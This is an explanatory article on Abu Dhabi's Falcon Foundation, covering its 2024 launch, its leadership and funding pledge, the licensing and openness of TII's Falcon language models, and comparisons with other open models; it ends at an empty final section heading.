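# The Falcon Foundation: Abu Dhabi's Nonprofit for Open-Source Falcon Models

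## What is the Falcon Foundation, and why was it created?

The Falcon Foundation is a nonprofit that the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, announced on 13 February 2024. Its stated purpose is to advance open-source generative AI, beginning with TII's Falcon language models. TII pledged US$300 million for projects. Most public information about the foundation comes from TII's launch announcement, *UAE's Technology Innovation Institute Launches 'Falcon Foundation'* (2024).

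### The research council and its three arms

TII belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), which the Abu Dhabi government set up in 2020 to decide what advanced research the emirate should pursue. The council works through three subsidiaries. According to ATRC (2025), ASPIRE looks for possible market uses, TII does the applied research for them, and VentureOne is the commercial arm. ATRC launched VentureOne, the youngest of the three, in January 2022 to "monetize all IP being generated at TII's centers and beyond" (TII, *Advanced Technology Research Council Announces New Commercialization Arm, Three New Specialized Research Centers*, 2022).

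None of the three had the main job of giving technology away and supporting the people who used it. A foundation could do that, though ATRC does not seem to have added one to its own structure. *Science and Technology into Sovereign Capability*, an ATRC profile that was online in September 2026, still describes the council as working through ASPIRE, TII and VentureOne, and lists the Falcon models among the council's achievements but not the Foundation.

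### Falcon in 2023

A large language model is a program that continues text. *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, a blog post from Hugging Face, an American company whose website hosts models for download, describes how it works. The program splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The weights are numbers, learned in training, that determine those probabilities. Falcon 40B has 40 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further for their own purposes, while everyone else has to send their text to a company that runs the model for them.

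TII's engineers started on Falcon's software in August 2022 and on its training in December, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023). TII first announced the model publicly on 15 March 2023, in *Abu Dhabi-based Technology Innovation Institute Introduces Falcon LLM* (2023). TII reported that it had trained the model on one trillion tokens with 75 percent of the compute (processing power) that OpenAI had used for GPT-3. It called Falcon a "proprietary LLM", with no mention yet of openness, and recommended it to companies and governments that wanted to keep confidential data on their own premises.

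Ten weeks later, TII changed its policy and put the weights online for both researchers and businesses. Epoch AI's *Falcon-40B* gives the release date as 25 May. Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, later told TIME (2024) that he hoped a free release would win the country credibility and talent. On 31 May, TII also waived the royalties it had first asked of commercial users. Its notice, *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023), contains the Foundation's main idea, as TII wrote that it wanted a "thriving ecosystem" of developers, researchers and businesses around the world.

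Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers* (2023) reported that the release "surprised many". Much of the surprise came from Falcon 40B's rise within days to first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, above Meta's LLaMA models. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B Dominates Leaderboard* (2023) lists the four tests behind the ranking: school science questions, common-sense inference, truthfulness, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

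Researchers soon disputed the result. Analytics India Magazine's *LLM Leaderboard Gone Wrong?* reported that the best known of them was Andrej Karpathy. They questioned the scores on one test, MMLU, because LLaMA had scored far lower on it than Meta's own paper claimed. Hugging Face reran MMLU with three scoring programs. Two of them looked only at the letter of the model's answer, and on these the largest LLaMA model scored about 64 percent and Falcon 40B scored 56 to 57. The leaderboard used the third program, which compared the probabilities of the full written answers, and on it Falcon led 52.7 to 48.8. MMLU was only one of four tests, so the rerun did not settle which model deserved first place overall, but it showed that Falcon's lead on MMLU depended on the scoring method.

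Falcon 180B followed on 6 September 2023. Almazrouei and colleagues trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 processors in Amazon's cloud and about fifteen times the compute of the 40B model. TII announced in *Technology Innovation Institute Introduces World's Most Powerful Open LLM* (2023) that it had again taken first place on the same leaderboard, this time among pretrained models. In the team's own tests, the model scored above GPT-3.5 and below GPT-4 on all four tasks they compared, though it beat GPT-3.5 by less than one point on MMLU.

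These rankings are now out of date, and Hugging Face has archived the leaderboard. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks both open and closed models, ranked Falcon 180B sixth of 23 at its release. By December 2026, Epoch AI's *Falcon-180B* listed it at 213th of 248, with Falcon 40B at 229th. But the Foundation was planned in the months when TII could still present Falcon as the best open model in the world, which helps explain the ambition of the launch.

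### From a prize to a company to a nonprofit

TII first tried to gather outsiders around Falcon with a competition. When it released the weights of Falcon 40B, it also called for proposals and offered a prize of computing time, which the Abu Dhabi Media Office described as "training compute power in the form of investment". TII's *Falcon 40B* (2023), a press release of 7 June, gives the terms. Applicants had to describe their objectives, method, expected results and likely impact, and provide a timeline and an estimate of the compute they needed. A TII unit of more than 40 AI scientists would judge the entries. VentureOne would supply the compute, and Al Bannai raised the possibility of partnering with the most promising developers.

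So the scheme was partly a research grant and partly a search for start-ups. Its outcome is unclear. In January 2026, TII's *Falcon 40B* page still listed the call as being in its "closing stages", with five entrants shortlisted and no winners named.

On 28 November 2023 ATRC launched a separate company, AI71, to sell products built on Falcon. VentureOne would take the company to market. The National's *Abu Dhabi launches new AI company in push to become a global tech hub* (2023) reported that AI71 would start with law, medicine, education and government. Customers would keep control of their data, which Al Bannai treated as the main selling point. Two days later the Department of Government Enablement (2023) announced that TAMM, Abu Dhabi's online portal for government services, would try out Falcon through AI71 to answer residents' questions.

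A company that sells products based on a free model has an incentive to stop giving the model away. Al Bannai addressed this concern at AI71's launch with "a firm commitment to perpetually open sourcing our Falcon AI models", as quoted in AGBI's *Abu Dhabi sets up business to leverage AI expertise* (2023). At that point, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi launches new global AI company*, AI71's three tasks were to support the community with open models, help customers build their own applications, and launch products in particular fields. The same outlet expected AI71 to take charge of Falcon's licensing and technical roadmap.

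Less than three months later, the Foundation became the second body responsible for the community work. Middle East AI News' *Could Falcon become the Linux of AI?*, published in the week of the Foundation's launch, gives the clearest account of how the two would divide it. AI71 would bring secure, finished products to market. The Foundation would support developers around the world who built on Falcon, and would provide the governance and continuity that large customers expect before they commit to software. It might also back open-source AI projects unrelated to Falcon.

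This division of roles is a trade journalist's interpretation, and TII's launch announcement did not mention AI71. It is a sensible arrangement, since outside developers have little reason to improve a model for free if one company collects the profit, and a nonprofit can offer them neutral ground. But the roles also overlapped later, when AI71 ran its own call for proposals and offered up to $50,000 of compute to developers who built on its Falcon platform, much as one would expect the nonprofit to do.

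### The launch and its stated aims

TII launched the foundation at the World Governments Summit, a yearly gathering of officials in Dubai. The announcement includes six aims that could in principle be checked, but TII set no dates or targets for them, so readers have to infer from the wording what would count as meeting each one.

The money was for open-source generative AI projects and for building "sustainable ecosystems" around them. Such spending leaves a record of recipients and sums, and produces code or models that other people can use. It would be harder to decide whether money TII spent on training its own next Falcon model should count, because it would fit the pledge's wording but TII would presumably have spent it anyway.

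TII also promised "cooperative decision-making among the contributors", who were to include developers, academics, companies and individuals. To keep this promise, the Foundation would have to let outsiders decide something TII would otherwise have decided alone, such as which languages the next model covers or what data goes into it. A committee with outside votes and published minutes would be good evidence that this was happening. A list of members would be weak evidence. So would the appointment of professors and industry figures as ambassadors, which TII planned, because ambassadors can speak for Falcon without having a say in its development.

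The Foundation's remit also includes adapting Falcon to "specific industries or sectors", which overlaps with the work of AI71. AI71 had already announced LAW71 for lawyers, RAZI71 for medicine and ASK71 for education. A legal or medical version of Falcon is therefore evidence of the Foundation's work only if the Foundation put its name to it and anyone can download it without becoming AI71's customer.

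The promise of "open computing resources" for research on Falcon is loosely worded. It most naturally means processor time for outside researchers, as in the 2023 call, and an open application process with published awards would fulfil it. Of the six aims, this is perhaps the one outsiders needed most, because free weights are of limited use to someone who cannot afford to run them. Almazrouei and colleagues note that Falcon 180B typically needs dedicated equipment, such as eight high-end processors, just to generate text. Further training requires more equipment.

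It is unclear whose governance TII meant by "transparent governance models". If TII meant the Foundation's own, the Foundation would need only a charter, a named board, rules for joining and yearly accounts to meet that aim, and most charities have these. If TII meant the governance of AI in general, the evidence would be published rules that another organisation had adopted. The announcement supports either reading, since TII also wrote of a "regulatory and legal framework for artificial intelligence" that would draw on best practice elsewhere.

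The last aim was to reduce dependence on outside vendors, so that an organisation can carry on if a supplier raises its prices or withdraws its product. The release of downloadable weights in May 2023 had already achieved much of this. A foundation could add upkeep (corrections, new versions, support) that would continue even if TII lost interest. Without that upkeep, a user who moves to Falcon has exchanged one supplier for another. TII's own independence was also limited, because Falcon 180B was trained in Amazon's data centres and Amazon had agreed to supply AI71 with compute.

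Press coverage on the day added little. Verdict (2024) reported that the Foundation's beneficiaries would be able to use and customise Falcon, but anyone who downloaded it could already do so.

### The comparison with Linux

Linux is an operating system whose code anyone may use and change, and the Linux Foundation is the nonprofit that supports it. TII already had experience with this approach, since one of its research centres had joined Dronecode, a Linux Foundation body for open-source drone software, by January 2022. Middle East AI News said the Falcon Foundation appeared to be an attempt to do for language models what the Linux Foundation does for Linux, and to make Falcon the standard on which others build. It pointed out that the community around a technology often does more than the technology itself to decide which standard wins, as when VHS beat Betamax.

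It saw three advantages for Falcon. The first was money, because leaderboard places "come and go" and only steady investment keeps a model near the top. The second was a ready customer in the Abu Dhabi government, which wanted AI it could run under its own control, and software that meets a government's security demands will probably satisfy other large buyers. The third was that a government-backed foundation should find it easier to win over other governments than a company or a research group would. Serbia and the Brazilian state of São Paulo signed memoranda of understanding on Falcon at the same summit.

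These strengths of the sponsor make it likely that Falcon would have funds and some official users, but they are much weaker evidence that independent developers would join. Linux spread in large part because competing companies were willing to work on something that none of them owned. It is not obvious that they would do the same for a model with one government as its founder, funder and first customer.

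Middle East AI News was cautious about the rest. Meta's Llama was already well established, and Mistral, a new company, had beaten Llama within months and was valued at $2 billion by the end of 2023. Falcon would need a marketplace of products and the support of the big technology sellers, since large organisations tend to buy from large suppliers. The Foundation would have to achieve this quickly while keeping both the models and the products built on them in line with new laws such as the European Union's AI Act.

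It is hard to tell how large Falcon's community was at the start. TII claimed in September 2023 that more than 12 million developers were using the first release. Middle East AI News reported that "thousands" had downloaded the models that November, and "millions" the following February. Downloads are easier to count than developers, which may explain some of the gap.

Language models also can't be improved in small steps the way Linux can, a technical difference that the comparison leaves out. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can submit a fix for the next version. Outsiders can contribute data, tests or specialised versions of a language model, but a new base model needs a new training run, which somebody has to pay for. The promises of compute and shared decisions therefore matter more to the comparison than the free download does.

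## Who leads the Foundation, and who pays for it?

When TII announced the Foundation, it mentioned no chair, board, chief executive or other leader, and did not give the Foundation's legal form. TII described itself as "a founding member", which suggests that there were or would be others, but it named none. The only press contact on the newswire copy of the announcement was TII's senior director of communications.

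Web searches in English and Arabic for a charter, a registration or an appointment turn up only the announcement and its reprints, though an official register could hold an entry that such searches miss. The Foundation does not appear to have its own website, and TII's Falcon site lists it only as a news item.

The Foundation may be a registered nonprofit whose officers TII never publicised. If so, they would normally have a legal duty to serve its purpose. Or it may be a programme inside TII, which TII could redirect or close at any time. The difference matters to developers deciding whether to build on Falcon.

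### The people associated with it

Faisal Al Bannai, ATRC's secretary general, and Ray O. Johnson, then TII's chief executive, spoke for the Foundation at its launch. Johnson, a former chief technology officer of the American defence company Lockheed Martin, invited supporters of open source around the world "to join us". TII had appointed him in August 2021. He left fourteen weeks after the launch, and on 21 May 2024 TII announced that Najwa Aaraj had succeeded him.

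Computer Weekly's *Falcon and beyond*, an undated article evidently published after the change, still calls Johnson TII's chief executive. It also repeats Al Bannai's statement from the launch almost word for word, so the writer may have worked from old press material. TII's own notices are better evidence, and they are consistent with Johnson's biography at Boom Supersonic, an American aircraft company, which credits him with building up TII "in less than three years". He is now an operating partner at Bessemer Venture Partners, an investment firm.

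Aaraj is a cryptographer who had led two of TII's research centres. Before that, according to OIST's *Najwa Aaraj*, she was a senior vice president at DarkMatter, a cybersecurity company that Al Bannai founded. She was still chief executive of TII, the Foundation's only known member, in October 2026, when the Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) quoted her on a new set of Falcon models. TechTarget's *Najwa Aaraj* also lists her as chief executive of QuantumGate, which sells protection against future quantum computers and is part of VentureOne, ATRC's commercial arm.

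Hakim Hacid, who leads TII's AI research, came closest to explaining how the Foundation would work. The Global Federation of Competitiveness Councils (GFCC), an international body to which TII belongs, interviewed him for *Newly launched Falcon Foundation wants to boost the development of open-source AI*. Hacid had joined TII in 2022 from Zayed University in the UAE, and had earlier spent six years at Bell Labs. He was acting chief researcher at the time of the interview, and TII made the appointment permanent in September 2024. Al Bayan still called him chief researcher in October 2026.

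It is reasonable to believe that Mérouane Debbah helped to conceive the Foundation, but there is no public evidence that he ever ran it. Khalifa University's *Merouane Debbah*, his staff page at the Abu Dhabi university where he is now a professor and senior director of the Digital Future Institute, credits his work with leading to NOOR (an Arabic language model of 2022), Falcon and the Foundation. INSEAD's *Open Source AI, Ecosystems & National Adaptation* (2024), a notice for a business-school seminar in June 2024, lists him as TII's senior AI adviser, so he was certainly close to the project. But universities use staff pages to praise their professors, and TII did not mention him at the launch.

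None of the five appears anywhere with a title at the Foundation itself. Al Bannai probably has the most authority over it, because he heads the council that oversees TII.

### Al Bannai's case for giving Falcon away

Al Bannai came to AI from business. According to Thomas's profile *Man on a Mission*, in the October 2024 issue of Inc. Arabia, Al Bannai founded Axiom Telecom in 1997 and built it into a US$2.5 billion distributor of mobile phones. He launched DarkMatter in 2014. In 2019 the UAE chose him to run EDGE, a new defence and technology group formed from more than 25 existing entities, and he later became its chairman. He has led ATRC since its creation in 2020 and also advises the UAE's president on strategic research and advanced technology. Al Bayan identified him by both titles in October 2026.

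According to *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, a January 2025 Wired feature detailed years of covert hacking and mass surveillance by the Emirati government and DarkMatter against journalists, human rights activists and opponents. CSIS does not name Al Bannai in that passage.

Al Bannai's argument for releasing Falcon started with the UAE's reputation. Perrigo reported in TIME in March 2024 that the version released in September 2023 cost several million dollars to train, and that Al Bannai thought a better reputation for the country would be all the return the government needed. Al Bannai said this worked, and that before Falcon "we were not on the map". Philipp Schmid, a researcher at Hugging Face, partly supported this account. He told Perrigo that the UAE had not been well known for training models, and that people in the field learned more or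 less overnight that it could.

The other expected return was talent, for which the evidence is weaker. Al Bannai told Thomas that ATRC's first objective was to make the UAE a destination for researchers, and that some of those who came had received long-term visas or even citizenship. Hacid, however, told GFCC that it was still hard to attract AI experts to the region. *The new playbook for AI leadership* (Ray, Pan and Brens, 2026), an Atlantic Council study, cites a Stanford index that ranks the UAE 22nd of 24 countries for its concentration of AI talent. The ranking suggests that the UAE has found it easier to gain recognition than to attract AI experts, though it cannot show what would have happened without Falcon, and the country started from a low base.

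Al Bannai has also argued from principle, telling Thomas that "AI should not be controlled by the few" and that ATRC had opened Falcon so that more people would collaborate on building it. He told TIME that countries need a good open-source alternative to the "proprietary AI from the large players".

He combines this with a plan for making money. Everyone would share the base model, and each company would then specialise it for a field such as medicine or law and keep the result to itself. He told Thomas that these products would not be open source and would be set apart by data that competitors can't get. "The real jewel is in the private data," he said. TIME reported that he saw an advantage in the UAE's willingness to train future proprietary models for government and business clients on private records, such as those of hospitals and state-backed industries.

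These aims are partly compatible. Many businesses sell products built on software that they share with their rivals, and a hospital in another country could train Falcon on its own records, as an Emirati one could. A free base model therefore helps anyone who already has good data much more than it helps a small developer with none. If the private data really is the most valuable part of the system, the Emirati state and its clients keep that part for themselves.

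The argument about control has a larger gap, because free weights let many people use and alter a finished model without giving them a say in the next one. To give them that say, TII would have to share decisions, as it promised at the launch. More recently, Al Bannai has emphasized national ownership. Al Bayan quotes him as saying that owning these capabilities in the UAE gives the country real freedom to keep developing them and to set its own priorities. He was introducing a model for the Emirati dialect, where national ownership is a natural theme, so he may not have changed his mind. Still, a country can't keep the final say over its priorities and also give outside contributors a real share in setting them, even if it publishes the results for everyone.

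The reputation gained from releasing models can also fade, and Falcon no longer has the high rankings that won it attention in 2023. If a government gives models away to be noticed, it has less reason to pay for the next one if nobody notices, unless it has another motive. Al Bannai's talk of freedom suggests that it does, but wanting to own the technology is a reason to build models, not necessarily to share them.

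### Tracing the US$300 million

TII said it was "committing to provide" US$300 million for open-source projects, which it summarised as "future project funding". Later accounts named a different donor and described a different kind of gift.

| Account | Whose money | What kind |
|---|---|---|
| TII, at the launch | TII | A commitment to fund future projects |
| Middle East AI News, the same week | The Abu Dhabi government | Funding already provided |
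| GFCC, 2024 | TII | An "initial endowment" |
| Fast Company ME, 2026 | ATRC | A pledge for work on Falcon |

Whether the pledge came from ATRC or TII, it is very likely public money. Middle East AI News pointed out that the Abu Dhabi government owns both, and Thomas adds that TII's research money normally comes through ASPIRE, once a client has approved the project. Which of the two made the pledge matters mainly if plans change. TII's management could presumably cut a sum in TII's own budget, while a separate allocation by ATRC would be safer from a change of mind at the institute.

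Whether the money was a commitment or an endowment matters more. A donor who endows a foundation hands over a capital sum, which the foundation owns and usually invests. If the Foundation held US$300 million and spent 4 percent a year, it could give away US$12 million annually without TII's approval, for as long as its investments earned enough to replace what it spent. A commitment leaves the money with the donor until there is a project to spend it on. The donor can choose the projects, slow the payments, or never pay the full amount.

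GFCC is the only one of these sources to use the word "endowment". It might have had inside knowledge, because Johnson joined its board in 2022 while running TII. But its article is a friendly profile of a member, and the writer may just have used a word that people associate with foundations. Wamda's *UAE launches $300 million Falcon Foundation to develop open-source AI* (2024) similarly described the pledge as a "$300 million non-profit foundation" above a copy of the press release, which promised no such transfer. TII's own phrase is the safest description.

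Fast Company ME's *The UAE's big bet on openness is paying off* describes the pledge more narrowly than TII's announcement did, saying that ATRC committed the money to support continuing open-source work on the Falcon series. On that reading, TII could spend the whole sum on its own next models and still keep the promise. The article mentions the pledge only in passing, two years after the event, so it is not strong evidence of what ATRC intended. But TII republished the article on its own website, which suggests that the institute had no great objection to the description.

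No payment, schedule or set of accounts for the US$300 million has turned up in public. The UAE does not disclose its total investment in AI either, according to CSIS, which puts it at many tens of billions of dollars or more. The pledge would be a very small part of that total even if TII paid all of it, but it is large compared with Falcon's reported training costs. If the 2023 model cost several million dollars to train, as Perrigo reported, US$300 million would have covered dozens of training runs on that scale.

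### State money and independence

There is a good case for state sponsorship of open models. GFCC argues that such models cannot cover their own costs and depend on large outside funding. A company that gives a model away has to recover the cost elsewhere, and its shareholders may lose patience, whereas Abu Dhabi can treat the cost as a public investment. Ray and colleagues find that because the UAE plans decades ahead (its current plans run from 2021 to 2071), officials can back large projects beyond a single budget cycle.

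The state also brings users. By September 2024, TIME reported, the UAE was introducing a version of Falcon in its healthcare system, and Uzbekistan, Serbia and São Paulo had signed deals to use the models. A health service that relies on a model needs someone to maintain that model, which gives the government a practical reason to keep paying. It is less clear that this helps the Foundation itself, since a ministry can get what it needs from TII or buy it from AI71, as Abu Dhabi's services portal did when it tried Falcon.

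This patience also lasts only while the sponsor's priorities stay the same. Ray and colleagues observe that government-linked funders in the UAE have their own mandates, time horizons and preferred sectors, which influence which ventures get money. They were writing about start-ups, but the point also applies to a nonprofit with a single known donor. Their centre receives support from the UAE's embassy, and Google supported the study, so they are unlikely to have been looking for reasons to be harsh. Falcon also has competition for official favour, and the government can now get credit for open AI without it. Fast Company ME describes K2 Think, an open model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Emirati company G42, as part of the same national effort.

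The more serious worry is that the funder controls what it funds. The European Open Source AI Index's *Falcon* entry, an independent assessment of how open the models are, names TII as the organisation behind Falcon-H1, the 2025 generation, which TII released under its own Falcon licence. TII trains the models, sets the terms of use, and is the Foundation's only known funder. Al Bannai's council oversees both TII and VentureOne, which took AI71 to market. If the interests of outside developers and AI71 conflicted, every side would include people who answer to the same council.

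A foundation could guard against this if it owned the models, held its money outright, or had enough outsiders on its board to block a change of licence. TII has announced none of these. There is also little outside pressure to make up for their absence. Ray and colleagues say that the UAE's way of governing AI lets it move quickly but leaves less room for public debate and independent oversight.

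Hacid told GFCC that political pressure to close Falcon might become a problem, and that he trusted the community to push back. But while the community could keep using the versions it had already downloaded, it could not make TII release the next one.

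## How open are the Falcon models?

TII calls Falcon open source. It has released the weights of most Falcon models and some of the training data for the early ones, but its training code does not appear to be public. How open a language model is depends on which of these three its developer releases, and whether it documents them. With the weights, anyone can run the model and train it further. With the data, outsiders can also check what the model was trained on, including how much Arabic text the data contains and whether it includes questions later used to test the model. With the code as well, and enough compute, they could repeat the training or try to improve on it.

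The usual strict standard for open-source AI comes from the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that decides which software licences count as open source. Under version 1.0 of its definition, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, change and share it. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". Developers may hold back data they cannot share, but they must describe all the training data and list where others can get any that is public or for sale. A model that falls short of this standard but whose weights anyone can download is open-weight. The Initiative uses "open source" and "open-weight" as separate terms in *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026).

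TII's own licences make a similar distinction, between source and object. In software, programmers edit the source code and the machine runs the object code. The *Falcon 2 11B TII License Version 1.0* (2024) counts training datasets as source and a trained model as object, and it describes TII's initial release as "in Object form only". The other Falcon licences have nearly the same wording. So even by TII's definitions, it has released the trained models but not the source.

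### The licences

When TII released the weights of Falcon 40B on 25 May 2023, it announced that the model was "now open source for research and commercial use", in a post that Gulf Business reproduced. But the *TII Falcon LLM License Version 1.0* (2023) required any business that expected to earn revenue from Falcon to ask TII for permission first. TII would then set a royalty, by default 10 percent of any revenue above $1 million a year that came directly or indirectly from the model.

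Other users paid nothing, but if they shared a modified Falcon, they had to use the same licence and provide the source, including any data they had used for further training. TII exempted Falcon itself from that rule, so it required more openness from academics and hobbyists than it offered them.

On 31 May TII switched Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0, a widely used software licence approved by the Open Source Initiative. Users may run, change and sell the model for any purpose without asking or paying, and they also get a licence to the patents it relies on. Their main obligations are to pass on the licence and its notices and to mark the files they have changed. Falcon 40B would still fail the Initiative's definition of open-source AI because it lacks code and full data information, but its legal terms are as open as those of any Falcon model.

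That September, TII released Falcon 180B under its own licence, which added conditions to the Apache text. TII kept most of these conditions in its 2024 licences. Anyone who makes a public statement about a model derived from Falcon must include a sentence crediting TII. Users must also follow TII's acceptable use policy and include its restrictions in their agreements with anyone they pass the model to.

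TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for its current licence bans four things: breaking the law, exploiting or harming minors or other living beings, spreading verifiably false information in order to harm people, and defaming, disparaging or harassing people. Most businesses could comply, but the wording is broad. Read literally, the ban on harming living beings would prevent a fishing company from using Falcon to plan its catch. Even a reasonable list of banned uses conflicts with the Initiative's rule that people may use the system for any purpose.

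TII can also change the policy at any time. Users have to follow the latest version on its website and are expected to check for updates. The licences don't limit what TII can add to the policy, so a use allowed today could be prohibited next year, even though the copyright licence is otherwise "perpetual" and "irrevocable" and TII has not reserved a general right to rewrite it. A court might refuse to enforce a drastic change, but a company that builds on a recent Falcon model still takes on a risk that it would not have with Falcon 40B.

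The Falcon 180B licence also restricted hosting. TII left that restriction out of its licences for Falcon 2 and Falcon Mamba, and in December 2024 it wrote the TII Falcon License, which it could apply to any model. Some model pages, such as TII's *Falcon H1 7B Base*, call this the "Falcon-LLM License", which is easy to confuse with the name of the 2023 licence that included a royalty.

Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM* described all Falcon models as open source under "an Apache 2.0-based license". The license text does come from Apache 2.0, but TII's additions make it a different license.

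The licences define TII to include any successor that it nominates in writing. TII could therefore transfer its powers over Falcon, including control of the acceptable use policy, to the Foundation. None of the 2024 licences mentions the Foundation, though TII wrote all of them after announcing it.

### Selling access to a Falcon model

The standard licence for Falcon 180B does not cover a cloud company that wants to run the model on its own machines and charge customers for sending requests to it. The company has to apply to TII, which can refuse or offer a separate licence with a fee. The restriction also applies to modified versions of the model, including fine-tuned ones.

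According to TII's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the company could, without permission, rent machines to a customer who runs a private copy of Falcon 180B on them, or sell a finished product, such as a contract-drafting tool, that uses the model in the background. The page describes the restriction as a ban on "monetizing" shared access, but the restriction in the licence also applies to free shared access.

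If the company picks the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 instead, the December 2024 licence lets it sell access without asking TII or paying a royalty. The company has to put the acceptable use rules into its customers' contracts, keep up with changes to those rules, and credit TII publicly if it has modified the model.

The newer licence is clearly better for this company. The older one let TII decide who could sell shared access to its largest model. Less than three months after that licence came out, ATRC launched AI71 to sell products built on Falcon. The clause may have been meant to protect that business, though the licence gives no reason for it.

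### Data, code and documentation

TII trained the first Falcon models mostly on RefinedWeb, a dataset it made by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Falcon Ascends*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, RefinedWeb supplied 820 billion of Falcon 40B's one trillion training tokens. The rest came from books, code, academic papers, technical documents and conversations on sites such as Reddit.

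TII put part of RefinedWeb online. The European Open Source AI Index calls it a "small sample", which seems harsh, since Almazrouei and colleagues give its size as 600 billion tokens. That is plenty to train a small model, but not enough to rebuild Falcon's full training set.

Almazrouei and colleagues also describe their methods and training software at length. TII published a similar report on Falcon-H1 in July 2025, which was a source for the index's assessment of the 34-billion-parameter version. The index's findings, as of September 2025, cover 14 criteria. In the table, the "tuned" model is the version that TII trained further to follow instructions. A model card briefly describes a model's design and testing, and a datasheet does the same for a dataset.

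| Criterion | Finding for Falcon-H1 |
|---|---|
| Base model data | Only a small sample available |
| Tuned model data | Described in TII's report |
| Base model weights | Available |
| Tuned model weights | Available |
| Training code | None found |
| Code documentation | None found |
| Hardware | Described in TII's report |
| Preprint | Available |
| Peer-reviewed paper | None found |
| Model card | Comprehensive |
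| Datasheet | None found |
| Packaged release | Earlier Falcon version only |
| API (access for other programs) | None found |
| Licence | Not open |

Falcon-H1 does well on weights and fairly well on written description, but badly on what an outsider would need to repeat the work. The entry for base model data is also less reliable than it appears, because the index relies on TII's description of the 2023 models, which does not establish what data Falcon-H1 was trained on.

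For the Foundation, the missing training code is probably the biggest problem. TII promised that contributors would share in decisions about Falcon's development, but they will find it hard to propose changes to code they cannot see.

### Releases since the Foundation's launch

TII released all of the following models under its own name.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 2 | May 2024 | 11 billion | Falcon 2 11B TII License |
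| Falcon Mamba | August 2024 | 7 billion | Falcon Mamba 7B TII License |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1 to 10 billion | TII Falcon License |
| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | Up to 34 billion | TII Falcon License |
| Falcon Arabic | May 2025 | 7 billion | No download at launch |
| Falcon-H1R | January 2026 | 7 billion | TII Falcon License |
| Falcon-H1 Arabic | January 2026 | 3, 7 and 34 billion | "Open-source", not named |
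| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 billion | Not named in Al Bayan's report |

AI in Arabia's *Falcon H1 Arabic* (2026) is the source for Falcon-H1 Arabic's sizes and vague licence, and it is a weaker source than TII's own licence texts. TII's *Falcon Perception* page on Hugging Face also lists several smaller model lines, including Falcon Edge and Falcon-H1-Tiny.

TII has not always released a model's weights at launch. Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model* reported that people could download Falcon-H1 immediately but not Falcon Arabic. This contradicts Inc. Arabia's statement that all Falcon models were available. TII's Hugging Face page later had a section for Falcon Arabic, so TII may have released the weights after launch.

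It is also unclear whether Falcon-Emirati, the model for the Emirati dialect, is open. Al Bayan reported that TII had built it on Falcon-H1 Arabic and would offer it through Falcon Chat, an online service, but the newspaper did not mention a download.

Users get much less freedom when they access a model through a service than when they download its weights. For example, under the terms of TII's Falcon phone app, in force since November 2025, TII owns the app's outputs, can suspend users it believes have broken the rules, and bars users from building competing services with the app. The TII Falcon License imposes none of these conditions on people who download a model.

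### The Institute of Foundation Models

Another Abu Dhabi institute, the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), has been much more open. It belongs to Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, one of the makers of K2 Think. In January 2026, IFM, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras released K2 Think V2, which has 70 billion parameters. Fast Company ME reported that the university also published the pre-training data, details of how it selected that data, instructions for building the model, and checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

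IFM followed this in September with six models called K2 Horizon, the largest with 375 billion parameters. Reuters reported in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026) that the release included weights, data, code, methods and checkpoints, so researchers could retrace the training and reproduce the results. Eric Xing, IFM's founder, told Reuters that openness and competitive performance "are not mutually exclusive". Reuters did not name the licence, so K2 Horizon may not meet every part of the Open Source Initiative's definition. However, IFM has published the kinds of material that are missing for Falcon.

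TII would therefore find it hard to argue that a lab in Abu Dhabi cannot publish its data and code. It may have narrower reasons for not doing so, such as lacking the right to redistribute some of the text. Al Bannai's point about the value of private data does not explain the decision, because he was talking about specialised products, not the base model.

### Hacid's case for TII's approach

Hacid has made the case mostly in terms of access. In Rest of World's *The UAE is giving away its advanced AI*, he argued that everyone should be entitled to use AI, not just a privileged minority. He reported strong interest from schools, governments and businesses in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America, which want to adapt Falcon to their own languages and teaching methods. For that they mostly need the weights and a free licence; a school that wants a tutor in its own language, for example,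 has little use for TII's training code.

He has also defended TII's move towards smaller models, saying in Inc. Arabia that the smallest Falcon-H1 models make AI practical on local devices, where privacy and speed matter. Smaller models make Falcon more open in a way that the Initiative's definition does not measure, because most people who could download Falcon 180B lacked the equipment to run it.

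Hacid defends keeping some control over Falcon on safety grounds. He told Rest of World that TII reserves the right to update its terms or add other measures if safety concerns arise, and the outlet reported that TII was building tools to observe how people use Falcon and prevent misuse. The acceptable use policy gives TII legal grounds to act against, for example, a company that sells a harassment tool built on Falcon. But TII cannot switch off a copy that someone runs on their own machine, and would struggle even to learn of it. People who intend harm are also the least likely to read the terms, so uncertainty about future terms mainly affects law-abiding businesses.

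Hacid also called Falcon a "trusted and transparent alternative". That is fair if transparency means that users can run the model and test it themselves. But a hospital that wanted to know what data Falcon-H1 was trained on would have to rely on TII's description, whereas it could examine K2 Horizon's training data.

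## What has the Foundation done since 2024?

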